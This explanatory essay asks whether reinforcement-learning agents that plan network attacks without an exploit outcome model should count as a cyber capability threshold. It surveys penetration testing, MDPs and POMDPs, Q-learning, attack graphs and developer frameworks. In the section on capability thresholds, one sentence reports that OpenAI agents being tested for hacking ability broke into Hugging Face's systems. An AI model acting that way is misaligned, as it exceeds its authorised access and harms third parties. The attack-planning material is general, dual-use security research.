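# Whether reinforcement learning that plans network attacks without an exploit model should count as a cyber capability threshold

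## Network attacks, automated planning and capability thresholds

In automated penetration testing, software rather than a human specialist decides how to attack a network that its owner wants tested. The software chooses which machines to probe, which known weaknesses to try and in what order, usually without a full picture of the network. Since 2018, researchers have used reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) to train programs to make these choices, mostly on simulated networks. The programs start without a description of what each attack will do.

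Companies that build large AI models have adopted capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability, in hacking and other fields, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. If a program can learn to attack a network without anyone telling it how the attacks behave, should that ability count as such a threshold? The answer depends largely on what the program is not told, so the basic terms need careful definition.

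### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, cover weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty software. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes vulnerabilities to flaws, features and user error. A flaw is a mistake in design or implementation. A feature works as intended but can be misused, as when criminals hid malicious code in the macros of Word documents. User error includes choosing an easily guessed password or, for an administrator, failing to install fixes.

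An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain access the attacker should not have. Guessing a password takes advantage of a vulnerability but needs no exploit in this sense. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, the exploit is called a zero-day, and there is no fix to install. Once a flaw is public, the maker usually releases a fix, and the exploit then works only against machines whose owners have not installed it.

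An attacker can use an existing exploit or write a new one. Metasploit, an open-source toolkit that dates from 2003, holds a library of ready-made exploits. Someone who knows what software a machine runs can search it for a matching exploit and launch it. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, an honours thesis at the University of Queensland, describes how such toolkits let a tester focus on the tactical question of which exploit to launch instead of the technical work of finding and developing it. To write a new exploit, someone has to find a flaw, perhaps in code that other people have already searched, and then work out how to use the resulting malfunction to take control of the machine.

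The NCSC makes nearly the same distinction between "commodity" tools, which anyone can get, and "bespoke" tools, which require specialist knowledge. Bespoke tools usually become commodities once their use is discovered, sometimes within days, so the public stock of exploits keeps growing through the work of people who write them. According to the white paper, attackers at every skill level tend to try commodity tools first, and these succeed because many organisations neglect basic precautions. This is a reason not to dismiss an attacker who can only choose from existing exploits.

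A penetration test is an authorised attack that assesses how secure a system is. According to NIST's *penetration testing*, most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities, on one machine or several, that give more access than any single one would. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides the work into five phases: discovering machines and the services they run, scanning these for weaknesses, exploiting one to get in, gaining higher privileges, and reporting the findings with recommended repairs. The work is slow, and skilled testers are scarce. Schwartz cites a 2015 Cisco estimate of more than a million unfilled security jobs worldwide, and gives the shortage as a main reason for automating penetration testing.

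### The stages of an intrusion

Hostile intruders have more to do than testers, since they must get in without permission and usually want to stay. The best-known account of the process is by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* focuses on patient, well-funded spies and divides an intrusion into seven stages, which it calls the intrusion kill chain, after a term in US military targeting. In reconnaissance, the intruder selects a target and, for instance, gathers staff email addresses from conference proceedings. Weaponization means packing an exploit and a remote-control program into a harmless-looking file, often a document. Delivery gets the file to the victim by email, through a website or on a USB stick, and exploitation is when the hidden code runs. Installation then leaves a backdoor, and command and control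 opens a channel from the infected machine to the intruder's server. In the last stage, actions on objectives, the intruder typically steals data but sometimes only uses the machine to reach another one.

Hutchins and colleagues chose the image of a chain because every link has to hold, so a defender who breaks one stops the intrusion. They think the security industry's preoccupation with zero-days misses this. An intruder with a new exploit may still fail because they reused an old server. On this view, the exploit is one component of an attack, and getting the rest of the sequence right is an ability in itself.

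Other organisations divide the process differently. The NCSC uses four stages (survey, delivery, breach and affect). ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists 15 goals an attacker may have, including stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine, hiding, and disabling the defenders' tools. The catalogue is based on real cases, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that the October edition added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

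Research on attack planning covers only a few of the middle stages of an attack. In Schwartz's simulator, for example, the attacker can scan a machine or launch an exploit at it, but no employee has to open an attachment and no defender detects or responds to the attack. An agent that does well there has shown some skill at finding and capturing machines, but hasn't been tested on a large part of what MITRE's catalogue describes.

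### Reinforcement learning, MDPs and POMDPs

Choosing the next scan or exploit is a sequential decision problem, in which each choice has an uncertain result and changes what is possible afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, starts in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Training repeats this loop many times, adjusting the agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, to increase the total reward. For an attack on a network, the state might record which machines the attacker controls and what is known about the others. The actions are scans and exploits, each aimed at a particular machine. The reward might be the value of any newly captured machine, minus a penalty for the action.

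The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Schwartz writes as a tuple of four parts:

⟨S, A, R, T⟩

S is the set of possible states and A the set of available actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. T is the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so that the route by which the agent got there makes no difference. Simon and colleagues add an initial state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

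r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with rₜ standing for the reward at step t.

In an MDP the agent can see which state it is in. An intruder generally cannot, because the software on a machine remains unknown until a scan or a failed attack reveals something about it. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, allows for this with three further parts:

⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, R, b₀⟩

Here Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) = P(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The initial belief b₀ assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in at the start. The agent cannot base its choices on the true state, so its policy maps beliefs to actions, and it updates its belief after each observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied these techniques from operations research to problems in AI in *Planning and acting in partially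 observable stochastic domains*.

*Reinforcement Learning*, by Sutton and Barto, teaches with a puzzle in which a player faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The player may open either door or listen first, which slightly reduces the total reward and points to the correct side 85% of the time. There are two states (tiger left, tiger right), three actions (listen, open left, open right) and two possible observations (growl from the left, growl from the right). If the player starts from even odds, one growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 85%. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, whereas a growl from the right would return it to 50%. A policy for this game is a rule about how sure to be before opening a door. If the player could see behind the doors, the puzzle would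 be a Markov decision process (MDP), and listening would only reduce the reward.

Attackers scan a network to learn about it. Simon and colleagues point out, however, that most reinforcement-learning research on penetration testing has modelled the task as a fully observable Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the agent information that a real intruder would have to gather.

Suppose nobody tells the player the 85% figure, or what opening a door brings. A player who knew the rules could calculate the best policy in advance, which is planning with a model. Without the rules, the player can still learn which habits work by playing a few thousand rounds. This is model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves its policy from experience, without receiving or building the transition function T. Learning this way takes many rounds, but an intruder on a live network does not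 get thousands of attempts, and real or virtual machines respond slowly. Researchers therefore mostly train agents in simulators.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Writing it down beforehand spares a company from having to start debating what counts as dangerous when a finished model is ready for release.

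OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels for cybersecurity and for each of the other areas it tracks. Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

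The company that builds the model thus also sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it, though the law has begun to affect this arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI tracks an area of capability in this way only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. Attack planning may not meet this last criterion, because a planner that picks from a public list of exploits uses tools that human attackers already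 have. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if its scale, its cost or the kind of person who can achieve it is new, so software that did a specialist's work for very little money could qualify.

Reaching a threshold can delay training and require more computing power for monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures were also a response to a recent incident in which other OpenAI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.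 On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. The evidence included unknown flaws that Astra had found in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and working exploits it had built from them. OpenAI released the model two days later with strengthened protections, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

The training that OpenAI paused was also reinforcement learning, so it is easily confused with the attack-planning research. For Astra, reinforcement learning is one stage in making a general-purpose model that can read code, write programs and run tools. The agents in the attack-planning literature are mostly small, specialised programs that choose from a fixed list of moves. Their sharing a training method with a model at the Critical level is very weak evidence that they share its abilities.

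### A model of exploits and a supply of exploits

Much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "the need for exploit models" in the abstract of Schwartz's thesis. Schwartz argued that earlier automated planners relied on a model of exploit outcomes, so someone had to supply, for instance, the probability that each exploit would succeed. Such a model is hard to keep accurate because software and attacks change quickly. Reinforcement learning offered a way around this need because an agent can learn a policy without knowing the transition function, T.

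Schwartz's agents had exploits, though an outsider can easily read "without an exploit model" as "without exploits". The simulator supplied a matching exploit for every service they might attack, and they had to learn which one to use where. They were like a player of the tiger puzzle who knows that the doors can be opened but not how far to trust what he hears. Breaking into networks without any ready-made exploit, stolen password or careless user would be a startling result, because a program would have to find flaws and write its own exploits, which is close to what put Astra at the Critical level.

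Organisations pay specialists who have the same public exploits as everyone else, because it is hard to know what to try next and on which machine. If software acquires that judgement, some intrusions that now need an expert will no longer need one. But it may help little against a well-maintained network, whose owner has already fixed the flaws that public exploits rely on. The disagreement over the threshold is therefore about how much an intruder's success depends on choosing well among exploits and how much on having one that still works.

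## What "without an exploit model" can mean

The designer of an attacking agent can withhold a map of the network, the exploits, or information about how the exploits behave. Reinforcement learning researchers usually withhold only the information about behavior, and even then the software that trains the agent tends to contain it. The credit an agent deserves for a successful attack depends on what it was given.

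### Maps, exploit lists, outcome models and simulators

A network map lists the machines and shows which of them can communicate. Clients give human testers a map in some tests but not others. Simon and colleagues explain that a white-box test starts with complete information about the system, a grey-box test with some and a black-box test with none. Schwartz's agents started with a map of every machine's address and connections, but had to scan a machine to find out what software it ran.

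An exploit list contains the ready-made exploits an agent may pick from. In a Markov decision process (MDP), it is part of A, the set of available actions. With five exploits and 16 machines, an agent has 80 possible attacks, plus its scans. Training changes how the agent chooses among these attacks but cannot add new ones.

An outcome model describes what each exploit does and when, or how often, it succeeds. *CyGym* (2025), which presents a simulator for studying cyberattacks, has a compact way of writing one. Each exploit e has a set Xₑ of device states in which it can work, a probability pₑ of working there, and an effect Δxₑ. If the device's state x belongs to Xₑ, then with probability pₑ the new state is

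x′ = x ∨ Δxₑ

The symbol ∨ is a logical OR, which sets a digit to 1 if the exploit's effect has a 1 in that position and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose three digits record whether a machine runs an outdated file server, whether the attacker has ordinary access and whether the attacker has administrator access. An exploit with the effect 010 turns 100 into 110, which gives the attacker ordinary access.

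A simulator also needs an outcome model to determine whether a simulated exploit works. In an example configuration for Schwartz's simulator, one service's exploit has an 80% chance of success and another's has 20%. When the agent launches an exploit, the program checks that the conditions hold, draws a random number and returns success or failure. The agent gets the result but cannot read the configuration. *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same separation in general terms. Its simulator has access to transition probabilities that "need not be available to the learning algorithm". Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes another simulator, CyberBattleSim, whose designers set the connections between machines in advance and plant the vulnerabilities that the agent exploits.

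This weakens one of the main arguments for using reinforcement learning here. Schwartz turned to it because people struggle to keep outcome models up to date, but whoever builds the simulator has to write one instead. C-CyberBattleSim, an extension of Microsoft's simulator that uses real vulnerability databases, describes accurate modelling of each vulnerability's outcome as critical and labelling the outcomes by hand as infeasible, so it automates the labelling (*MITRE ATT&CK Tactics Classification*). It bases the chance of success on a published rating of attack complexity (*POMDP Formulation*), which is a rough substitute for a measured success rate. Reinforcement learning saves the work of describing exploits only if the agent trains on real software, or if one set of rules can prepare it for many different targets.

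### The transition function as an outcome model

In an MDP, the outcome model is part of the transition function, T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a). Let s be a state in which the attacker can reach a file server but has not captured it, let a be an exploit aimed at that server, and let s′ be the same state with the server captured. Then T(s, a, s′) = 0.8 means that the exploit works 80% of the time. If the server runs software that the exploit does not affect, the value is 0. The transition function also covers the results of scans and the effects of firewalls.

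*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) describes three degrees of access an algorithm can have to T, the probabilities of each action's possible results. With the most access, the algorithm can query any action in any state and get the probability of every possible result. With less, it can still query any state but gets only one result at a time, drawn at random. With the least, it gets one random result and has to continue from the resulting state, although it can usually return to the start and try again. This last kind is the least informative but the easiest to obtain, since acting in the real world provides it automatically.

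Moerland and colleagues use the word "model" for any access that lets an algorithm query states in any order. On this definition, a program that can rewind a simulator and try several exploits from the same position has a model, even if it is never given their success rates. A model-free agent must therefore have no access to the success rates and, like an intruder on a live network, be unable to undo a move.

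### Learning which exploit to use without learning its odds

It may seem odd that a program could learn which exploit is better without working out how often each one succeeds. Q-learning, the method Schwartz used, does this by keeping a single number, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. The number estimates the total future reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After every step the algorithm adjusts it:

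Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The formula does not use T.

In a simple example, an attacker gets one attempt per episode at a machine worth 10 points, and each attempt deducts 1 point. Exploit A works 80% of the time and exploit B 20%. A planner that has these figures calculates 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 for A and 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 for B, and chooses A. A Q-learning agent without them might start with both estimates at 0 and a step size of 0.1. If its first attempt with A succeeds, the reward is 9 and the estimate for A rises to 0.9. If the next attempt with A fails, the reward is −1 and the estimate drops to 0.71. After a few hundred attempts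 with each exploit, the estimates hover around 7 and 1, and the agent also chooses A.

The agent chose correctly without storing the 80% figure. Its estimate combines the chance of success with the value of the machine, so an exploit that worked only 40% of the time on a machine worth 20 points would also score 7. In a longer attack, the estimate also includes the value of any steps that might follow.

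A model-based learner with the same experience might instead count 80 successes in 100 attempts with A, estimate a success probability of 0.8 and plan with that estimate. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of learning by whether the learner explicitly estimates the transition probabilities. Schwartz writes that the agent "explicitly learns the model of the environment", but Q-learning does not do this.

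The boundary is not sharp, however. Many model-free algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that such a buffer can count as an implicit model made of raw data.

The difference between model-free and model-based learning matters little for a capability threshold. Both kinds of learner start without an outcome model, and either could save an attacker from having to write one. Both still need the exploit list, and either may or may not have a map. A learner that trains in a simulator also depends on the outcome model in the simulator's rules.

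### Zennaro and Erdődi's capture-the-flag experiments

In *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Zennaro and Erdődi (2020) studied how far an agent can get if it starts with almost no knowledge. They used simplified versions of a hacking competition in which players exploit a vulnerability to reach a hidden token, the flag. They ran five simulations, all using Q-learning with a table of values. The agent typically lost one point for each attempt and gained 100 for reaching the flag. The list of actions was the same in every state, so the agent had to find out by trial which of them were possible.

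In the simplest simulation, a server had 64 ports (numbered channels through which programs accept connections), and one of them led to a vulnerable service. The agent could scan the server or send a known exploit to any port. The vulnerable port changed from round to round, so memorising it was useless. The best strategy was to scan, then attack the port the scan revealed. The agent needed almost 200 rounds to learn this. A human tester would need far fewer, because a person who reads "scan" and "exploit" already has a good idea what they do.

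The next simulation gave a 16-port server a defender, who noticed each scan with probability p and then moved the vulnerable service to another port. At p = 0.1 the agent still learned to scan first. At p = 1 a scan revealed nothing useful, and the agent could only guess. It took more than 16 attempts on average because it still scanned occasionally, which made the defender move the service again. Zennaro and Erdődi call the p = 1 case a max-entropy system, in which a failed action gives no information about any other action. Reinforcement learning depends on regularities in the target, so an agent has nothing to learn if a defender removes them.

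The remaining simulations tested ways of giving the agent a head start. In one, the target was a server with four ports, five possible services and four possible input parameters. Even this small setup has over two million states by the paper's estimate, so the researchers had the agent add entries to its table only for situations it met. After a million rounds the table had about 350,000 entries, but most of the improvement had come in the first few thousand rounds. In another, the target was a website with two to six files, and the researchers built in the assumption that all files work alike, so the table needed only about 180 states. After 100,000 rounds of training, the agent captured the flag in eight to ten steps, about as few as the task allows.

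In the last simulation, Zennaro and Erdődi returned to the four-port server and gave the agent examples of successful attacks, as a human expert might have carried them out. An agent with 100 examples and 100 rounds of its own practice did as well as an unaided agent after nearly 2,000 rounds. With 500 examples, it matched what the unaided agent achieved in 100,000 rounds. Neither came close to the best possible score.

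Zennaro and Erdődi conclude that reinforcement learning is attractive because designers can choose how much knowledge to supply and how much to leave for the agent to discover, since pure model-free learning quickly becomes impractical. The experiments support this, but the puzzles are tiny and a table of values is the least scalable form of Q-learning, so the particular savings may not carry over to other methods. The three kinds of help also differ greatly in how much information they give the agent. Adding table entries only when needed mainly saves memory and gives no hint about what to do, whereas 500 solved examples contain a great deal of information about which actions work. The agent with those examples had no outcome model in the strict sense, since nobody gave it a probability, but it did start with that information.

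The four-port simulation also included vulnerabilities that the paper describes as previously unknown. The agent found one by choosing a probing action, which made the simulator reveal the flaw. It then exploited the flaw by picking the name of an input parameter from a list of four, without having to work out what to put in it. So a vulnerability can be unknown to the agent at the start of a round even though the simulator's author has already written both the flaw and the action that exploits it.

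### Four invented cases

Imagine a company whose payroll database can be reached only through a web server and then a file server. Four programs try to get to it.

| Program | Map of this network | Exploit list | Outcome model it can read | Simulator used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with full tables | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Learner with an exploit list | Yes | Yes | No | A copy of this network |
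| Learner facing unseen machines | No | Yes | No | Many other networks |
| Agent that writes its own exploits | No | No | No | None with fixed outcome rules |

The planner calculates which sequence of exploits has the best chance of reaching the database. Its success would support the claim that software can choose the steps of an attack without a human, but people supplied all the facts it uses to choose them. If an update disables an exploit listed as 80% likely to succeed, the planner can try its next-best route after the exploit fails, but the 80% figure stays wrong until someone corrects it.

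The learner with an exploit list practises on a simulated copy of the company's network for, say, 100,000 rounds and finds a route to the database. Because nobody told it the odds, its success supports a stronger claim, that software can discover an effective attack through trial and error. It is still weak evidence that the program could attack a stranger's network. Someone had to know the company's network in detail to build the copy, which is easy for the owner and hard for an intruder. The program may also have memorised one route. Simon and colleagues warn that agents can memorise their training environment and then fail elsewhere, and note that studies of hidden-information attacks have typically used fixed networks.

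A learner that has never seen the company's network must scan, interpret the results and adapt. If it reaches the database, it has shown a more general skill at attack planning, which is the most that an agent with a fixed exploit list can demonstrate. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel et al., 2026) tested something close to this case with a fast simulator that generates new networks. An agent solved a network by gaining the required access to every machine marked as sensitive. Results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the training networks. In the 26-machine tests, agents with a form of memory trained on densely connected networks. They solved only about 19% of the test networks when the training examples were random, but over 90% with each of three methods that concentrated on the most instructive examples. On 40-machine networks, two standard algorithms trained on random examples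 solved about 37% and 15%, which *NASimJax* describes as too low to be a meaningful policy.

An "unseen" network in these experiments was only a new arrangement of familiar parts, because every network used the same two operating systems, three services and three further kinds of vulnerable program. The generator also guaranteed that each network could be solved. If the company's file server had no flaw that the listed exploits could use, none of this training would get the program past it. The agents also received part of the outcome model indirectly, because Simon and colleagues blocked exploits that could not work against a machine's combination of operating system and software. Zennaro and Erdődi's agents had to discover for themselves which exploits could not work.

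The agent that writes its own exploits might examine the file server's software, find an unreported flaw and write a program that uses it. It could then get into even a fully updated machine. Breaking into the file server would not show that the agent could plan the rest of the attack, such as how to reach the database from there. A learner with a good exploit list might be able to plan that route but have no exploit that gets it into the file server.

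A rule-based simulator cannot test exploit creation, because a simulated service is a label with properties and has no code in which to find a new flaw. *CyGym* makes no fundamental distinction between vulnerabilities and exploits, and assumes an exploit is available for every vulnerability. This is convenient for studying attack planning, but it leaves out the work the fourth program would have to do. Measuring that work requires giving the agent real software.

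## Attack planning with a hand-built model

Researchers were designing programs that planned attacks using an outcome model twenty years before Schwartz trained agents to attack without one. Over time, these programs handled more uncertainty about the target, and each advance changed what people had to write down beforehand.

### Attack graphs

By the late 1990s, scanners could check machines for known weaknesses. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories objected in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* that these tools checked a "laundry list" of conditions without working out how an intruder could combine them. They proposed an attack graph, which maps the ways an intruder could chain known exploits from one machine to another. Each node is a stage of the attack, such as having an ordinary user's access to a certain server. Each edge is an action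 that leads from one stage to the next, weighted by its cost, duration or chance of success.

People had to give the program three inputs. A library of attack templates described the steps of known attacks and the conditions each step required, such as a particular operating system version. A configuration file described the network's layout and each machine's software, patches and services. An attacker profile listed the intruder's assumed skills and equipment. The program would then match the templates against the configuration and the profile, for instance by working backwards from the intruder's goal.

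If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing a route is the product of the chances of its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this product into a sum:

−log P = (−log p₁) + (−log p₂) + … + (−log pₙ)

Each step now has a length, and the shortest route is the one most likely to succeed. Dijkstra's algorithm, which can also find the shortest route on a road map, finds this route quickly. For example, a route with two steps that have 90% and 50% chances of success has a 45% chance overall, while a route with three steps at 80% each has about a 51% chance, so the three-step route is better.

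The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Phillips and Swiler suggested estimating them by polling experts, running experiments, and putting test systems on the internet as a challenge to the security community. They expected the figures to be rough, so they recommended looking at every route close to the best one. They warned that maintaining the configuration files by hand would be "tedious, time-consuming and error-prone", and hoped software would collect most of the information. They had not yet built a graph of realistic size.

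A route through the graph can combine parts of several known attacks, so the program might report a sequence that nobody has tried, even though every step comes from the library.

The size of attack graphs soon became a serious problem. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a test of an earlier system in which the program took two hours to produce a graph for five machines and eight exploits. The graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Each node stands for a complete state of the network, and N yes-or-no facts allow up to 2ᴺ states. This example had 229 facts, which allow about 10⁶⁹ states, although an attacker could reach only a tiny fraction of them.

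Ammann and colleagues proposed assuming that once the conditions for an exploit hold, nothing the attacker does later makes them false. Under this assumption, which they called monotonicity, a program can store one node for each fact, with a note of which exploits can make it true, instead of tracking combinations of facts. The program starts with the facts that hold at the outset, adds those that one exploit can make true, then those that a second exploit can make true, and continues until no new facts appear. With A facts and E exploits, the work grows at worst in proportion to A² × E, whereas the number of states grows exponentially.

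Real attackers do sometimes lose options they had earlier. An exploit may use up a communication channel that another one needs, or repair the flaw it used. Ammann and colleagues argued that a clever attacker can usually work around such obstacles. They added that a laboratory at their university had been encoding exploits for over a year without finding one that fitted the assumption much worse than these. But they did not model defenders catching the intruder, which is a much larger omission if the question is whether an attack would succeed.

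### Exploits as preconditions and effects

Classical planning, a long-established branch of AI, also studies how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, credits Boddy and colleagues with introducing the security problem to that field in 2005. Their model covered attacks by insiders and included physical acts such as looking over someone's shoulder. A later model from Core Security, a company that sells penetration-testing software, focused on outsiders who exploit software flaws.

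In classical planning, a state s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action a has preconditions, which must all be in that set, and effects, which add facts to it or delete them. Sarraute (2013), in *Automated Attack Planning*, a doctoral thesis based on research at Core Security, gives a rule for the new state s′ that amounts to:

s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

If a precondition is missing, the planner cannot use the action.

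For example, the preconditions of an exploit for a flaw in a network-management program might be that the attacker controls machine X, that X can reach machine Y, and that Y runs the program on a particular edition of Windows. The effect is that the attacker also controls Y. The entry adds the exploit's usual running time to a total, which the planner tries to keep low. This is an outcome model without probabilities. It doesn't include the exploit's code, which the penetration-testing tool stores separately.

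Most of these preconditions stay the same throughout an attack. A planner that is given, at the start, which machines can reach one another and what each one runs can check those conditions once and discard every exploit that does not apply. Each remaining exploit has one requirement that can change, control of X, and one result, control of Y, so it works like a road from X to Y. If two exploits lead from X to Y, the planner uses the quicker one. If the goal is a single machine, the best plan is the shortest path to it. In the payroll database example, the path runs from the internet to the web server, then to the file server and then to the database.

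Hoffmann concedes that using a general planner for a problem this simple may seem surprising. He explains that an off-the-shelf planner saved Core Security development time and could handle several targets at once or more complicated actions. The company also modified the planner to offer users more than one route.

According to Hoffmann, the simple version rests on five assumptions:

- The planner knows the layout of the network.
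- It knows the configuration of every machine.
- The attacker's actions do not change the layout or the configurations.
- The attacker never loses anything already gained.
- Every action is a hop from a machine the attacker controls to a new one.

Hoffmann considers the third assumption harmless, because attackers only occasionally reconfigure a machine to make another exploit possible. He regards the first two as unrealistic for an outside attacker. Even the owner's testing tool cannot have complete configuration data, because individual users manage their own machines. Core Security's product therefore scanned the whole network first and gave the planner the most plausible configuration of each machine, which the planner used as if it were certain.

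### Commercial use and tests on real networks

Hoffmann reports that Core Security had been using this kind of planning commercially since 2010. He had a stake in this, as he advised the company and its product used a variant of his planner, Metric-FF. Sarraute, who worked in the company's research centre, also writes that its engineers built the research prototype into a product and shipped it to customers.

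In March 2010 the company's penetration-testing tool had about 700 exploits. The planner's model included almost 300 of them, the ones that work remotely. Each needed a separate entry for every operating system it supported, which produced up to 1,800 actions and 28,000 lines. A program filled in the requirements of each exploit from the tool's own records, and the running times came from the company's tests. People had done the hard work earlier, when they wrote and documented the exploits. Anyone who maintains a good toolkit may therefore get a basic outcome model with fairly little extra work, which would make the ability to plan without one less valuable to the best-equipped attackers.

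Planning was fast. Sarraute found that the quicker of two planners took 25 seconds to plan an attack in a network of 480 machines. Planning a twenty-hop route, which had more than sixty steps, took only a little longer than planning a short one. The plans were not always the cheapest. In a textbook puzzle about opening a safe, Metric-FF produced a plan to find a written copy of the combination for $75,000, although a bribe would have cost $20,000. The bribe required three steps, and the planner had searched only two-step plans.

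Sarraute's system also carried out its plans by passing each one back to the penetration-testing tool, which launched the exploits against the target network and used every captured machine as a base for the next step. Sarraute tested both real and simulated networks, but relied on a simulator for the large ones because his team had no network with hundreds of machines. The simulator could imitate 1,000 machines on one desktop computer, partly because it replaced each exploit with a label and decided by probability whether it worked. He reports planning times and memory use for these tests, but not how many plans succeeded on real machines. He notes that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail.

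By 2012, software could choose a route through a network and attack along it with real exploits, provided that people had supplied the exploits, the outcome model and detailed information about the network. Hoffmann wrote three years later that such planners were mainly useful in practice for finding attacks, "as opposed to actually executing them". A large organisation may have far more weaknesses than its staff can fix, and a planner can show them which combinations are the most dangerous. Although the software could also carry out attacks, Core Security's customers were defenders, who could benefit from a list of likely routes even if no program followed them.

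Tests on real networks remained rare. *HARMer* (2020), which aimed to automate the work of a red team (security staff who play the attacker), reviewed earlier planners and found that researchers had used only a few of them for red teaming. With so few tests, it is hard to judge how much a good plan improves an intruder's chances. But a capability threshold covering any program that can plan and carry out an attack with known exploits would have covered Sarraute's system, years before anyone proposed such thresholds for AI models.

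### Hoffmann's taxonomy

Hoffmann sorts models of attack planning by how freely the attacker's actions can interact and by how the model represents what the attacker does not know. In the models with the simplest interactions, every action is a hop between machines. In others, the attacker can gain assets such as passwords but never lose them, and in the most general ones, an action can have any effect. The way a model represents what the attacker does not know largely determines what people have to write down.

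| Where the model puts the uncertainty | What people must supply, besides the network's layout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (classical planning) | Each exploit's preconditions and effects, and every machine's configuration | The plan has no provision for an exploit that fails |
| In the results of exploits (MDP) | A success probability for each exploit | One failure has no bearing on the chances of other exploits |
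| In the configurations of machines (POMDP) | The result of every action on every possible configuration, and the initial probability of each configuration | The calculation is too large for more than a few machines |

The MDP version replaces the classical model's conditions about the target's software with a single probability that the exploit succeeds. Instead of requiring a particular edition of Windows, for example, an entry might give the exploit a 30% chance. Core Security already collected such statistics. Sarraute also built a planner that used success probabilities and handled up to 1,000 machines, mainly by assuming that each exploit succeeds or fails independently of the others.

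Replacing facts about the target with probabilities can overstate how much retrying helps. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and an attacker who keeps trying is bound to get in eventually. But if the target runs the wrong software, every attempt will fail. Schwartz's simulator checks the target's software first, so retrying helps only against machines that the exploit can affect.

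Hoffmann solves this by allowing each exploit only one attempt on each machine. He calls the simplest version of the resulting puzzle the Canadian Hacker Problem, after an older problem about a driver who discovers along the way that some roads are impassable. Unlike the driver, the hacker never needs to backtrack, because he can continue from any machine he has already captured.

The limit does not fix the other weakness of the MDP version. Two exploits may fail for the same reason, such as a protective feature that blocks both, so an attacker who has seen one fail should think the other less likely to work. The model can capture this only if it represents the reason for the failure.

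### A planner that keeps track of what it does not know

In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2012), Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann placed the uncertainty in the hidden state of the machines. In their model, the target's configuration fully determines whether an exploit works, but the attacker does not know that configuration.

A state records which machines the attacker controls and which others are within reach. For each machine not yet captured, it also records the relevant software, whether that software is vulnerable and whether it has crashed. Scans usually leave the state as it is and return an observation, such as an open port. Exploits also return an observation, success or failure. The attacker can give up at any point, which a planner needs as an option when every remaining action costs more than it is likely to gain. The reward for an action is

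r = rₑ + rₜ + r_d

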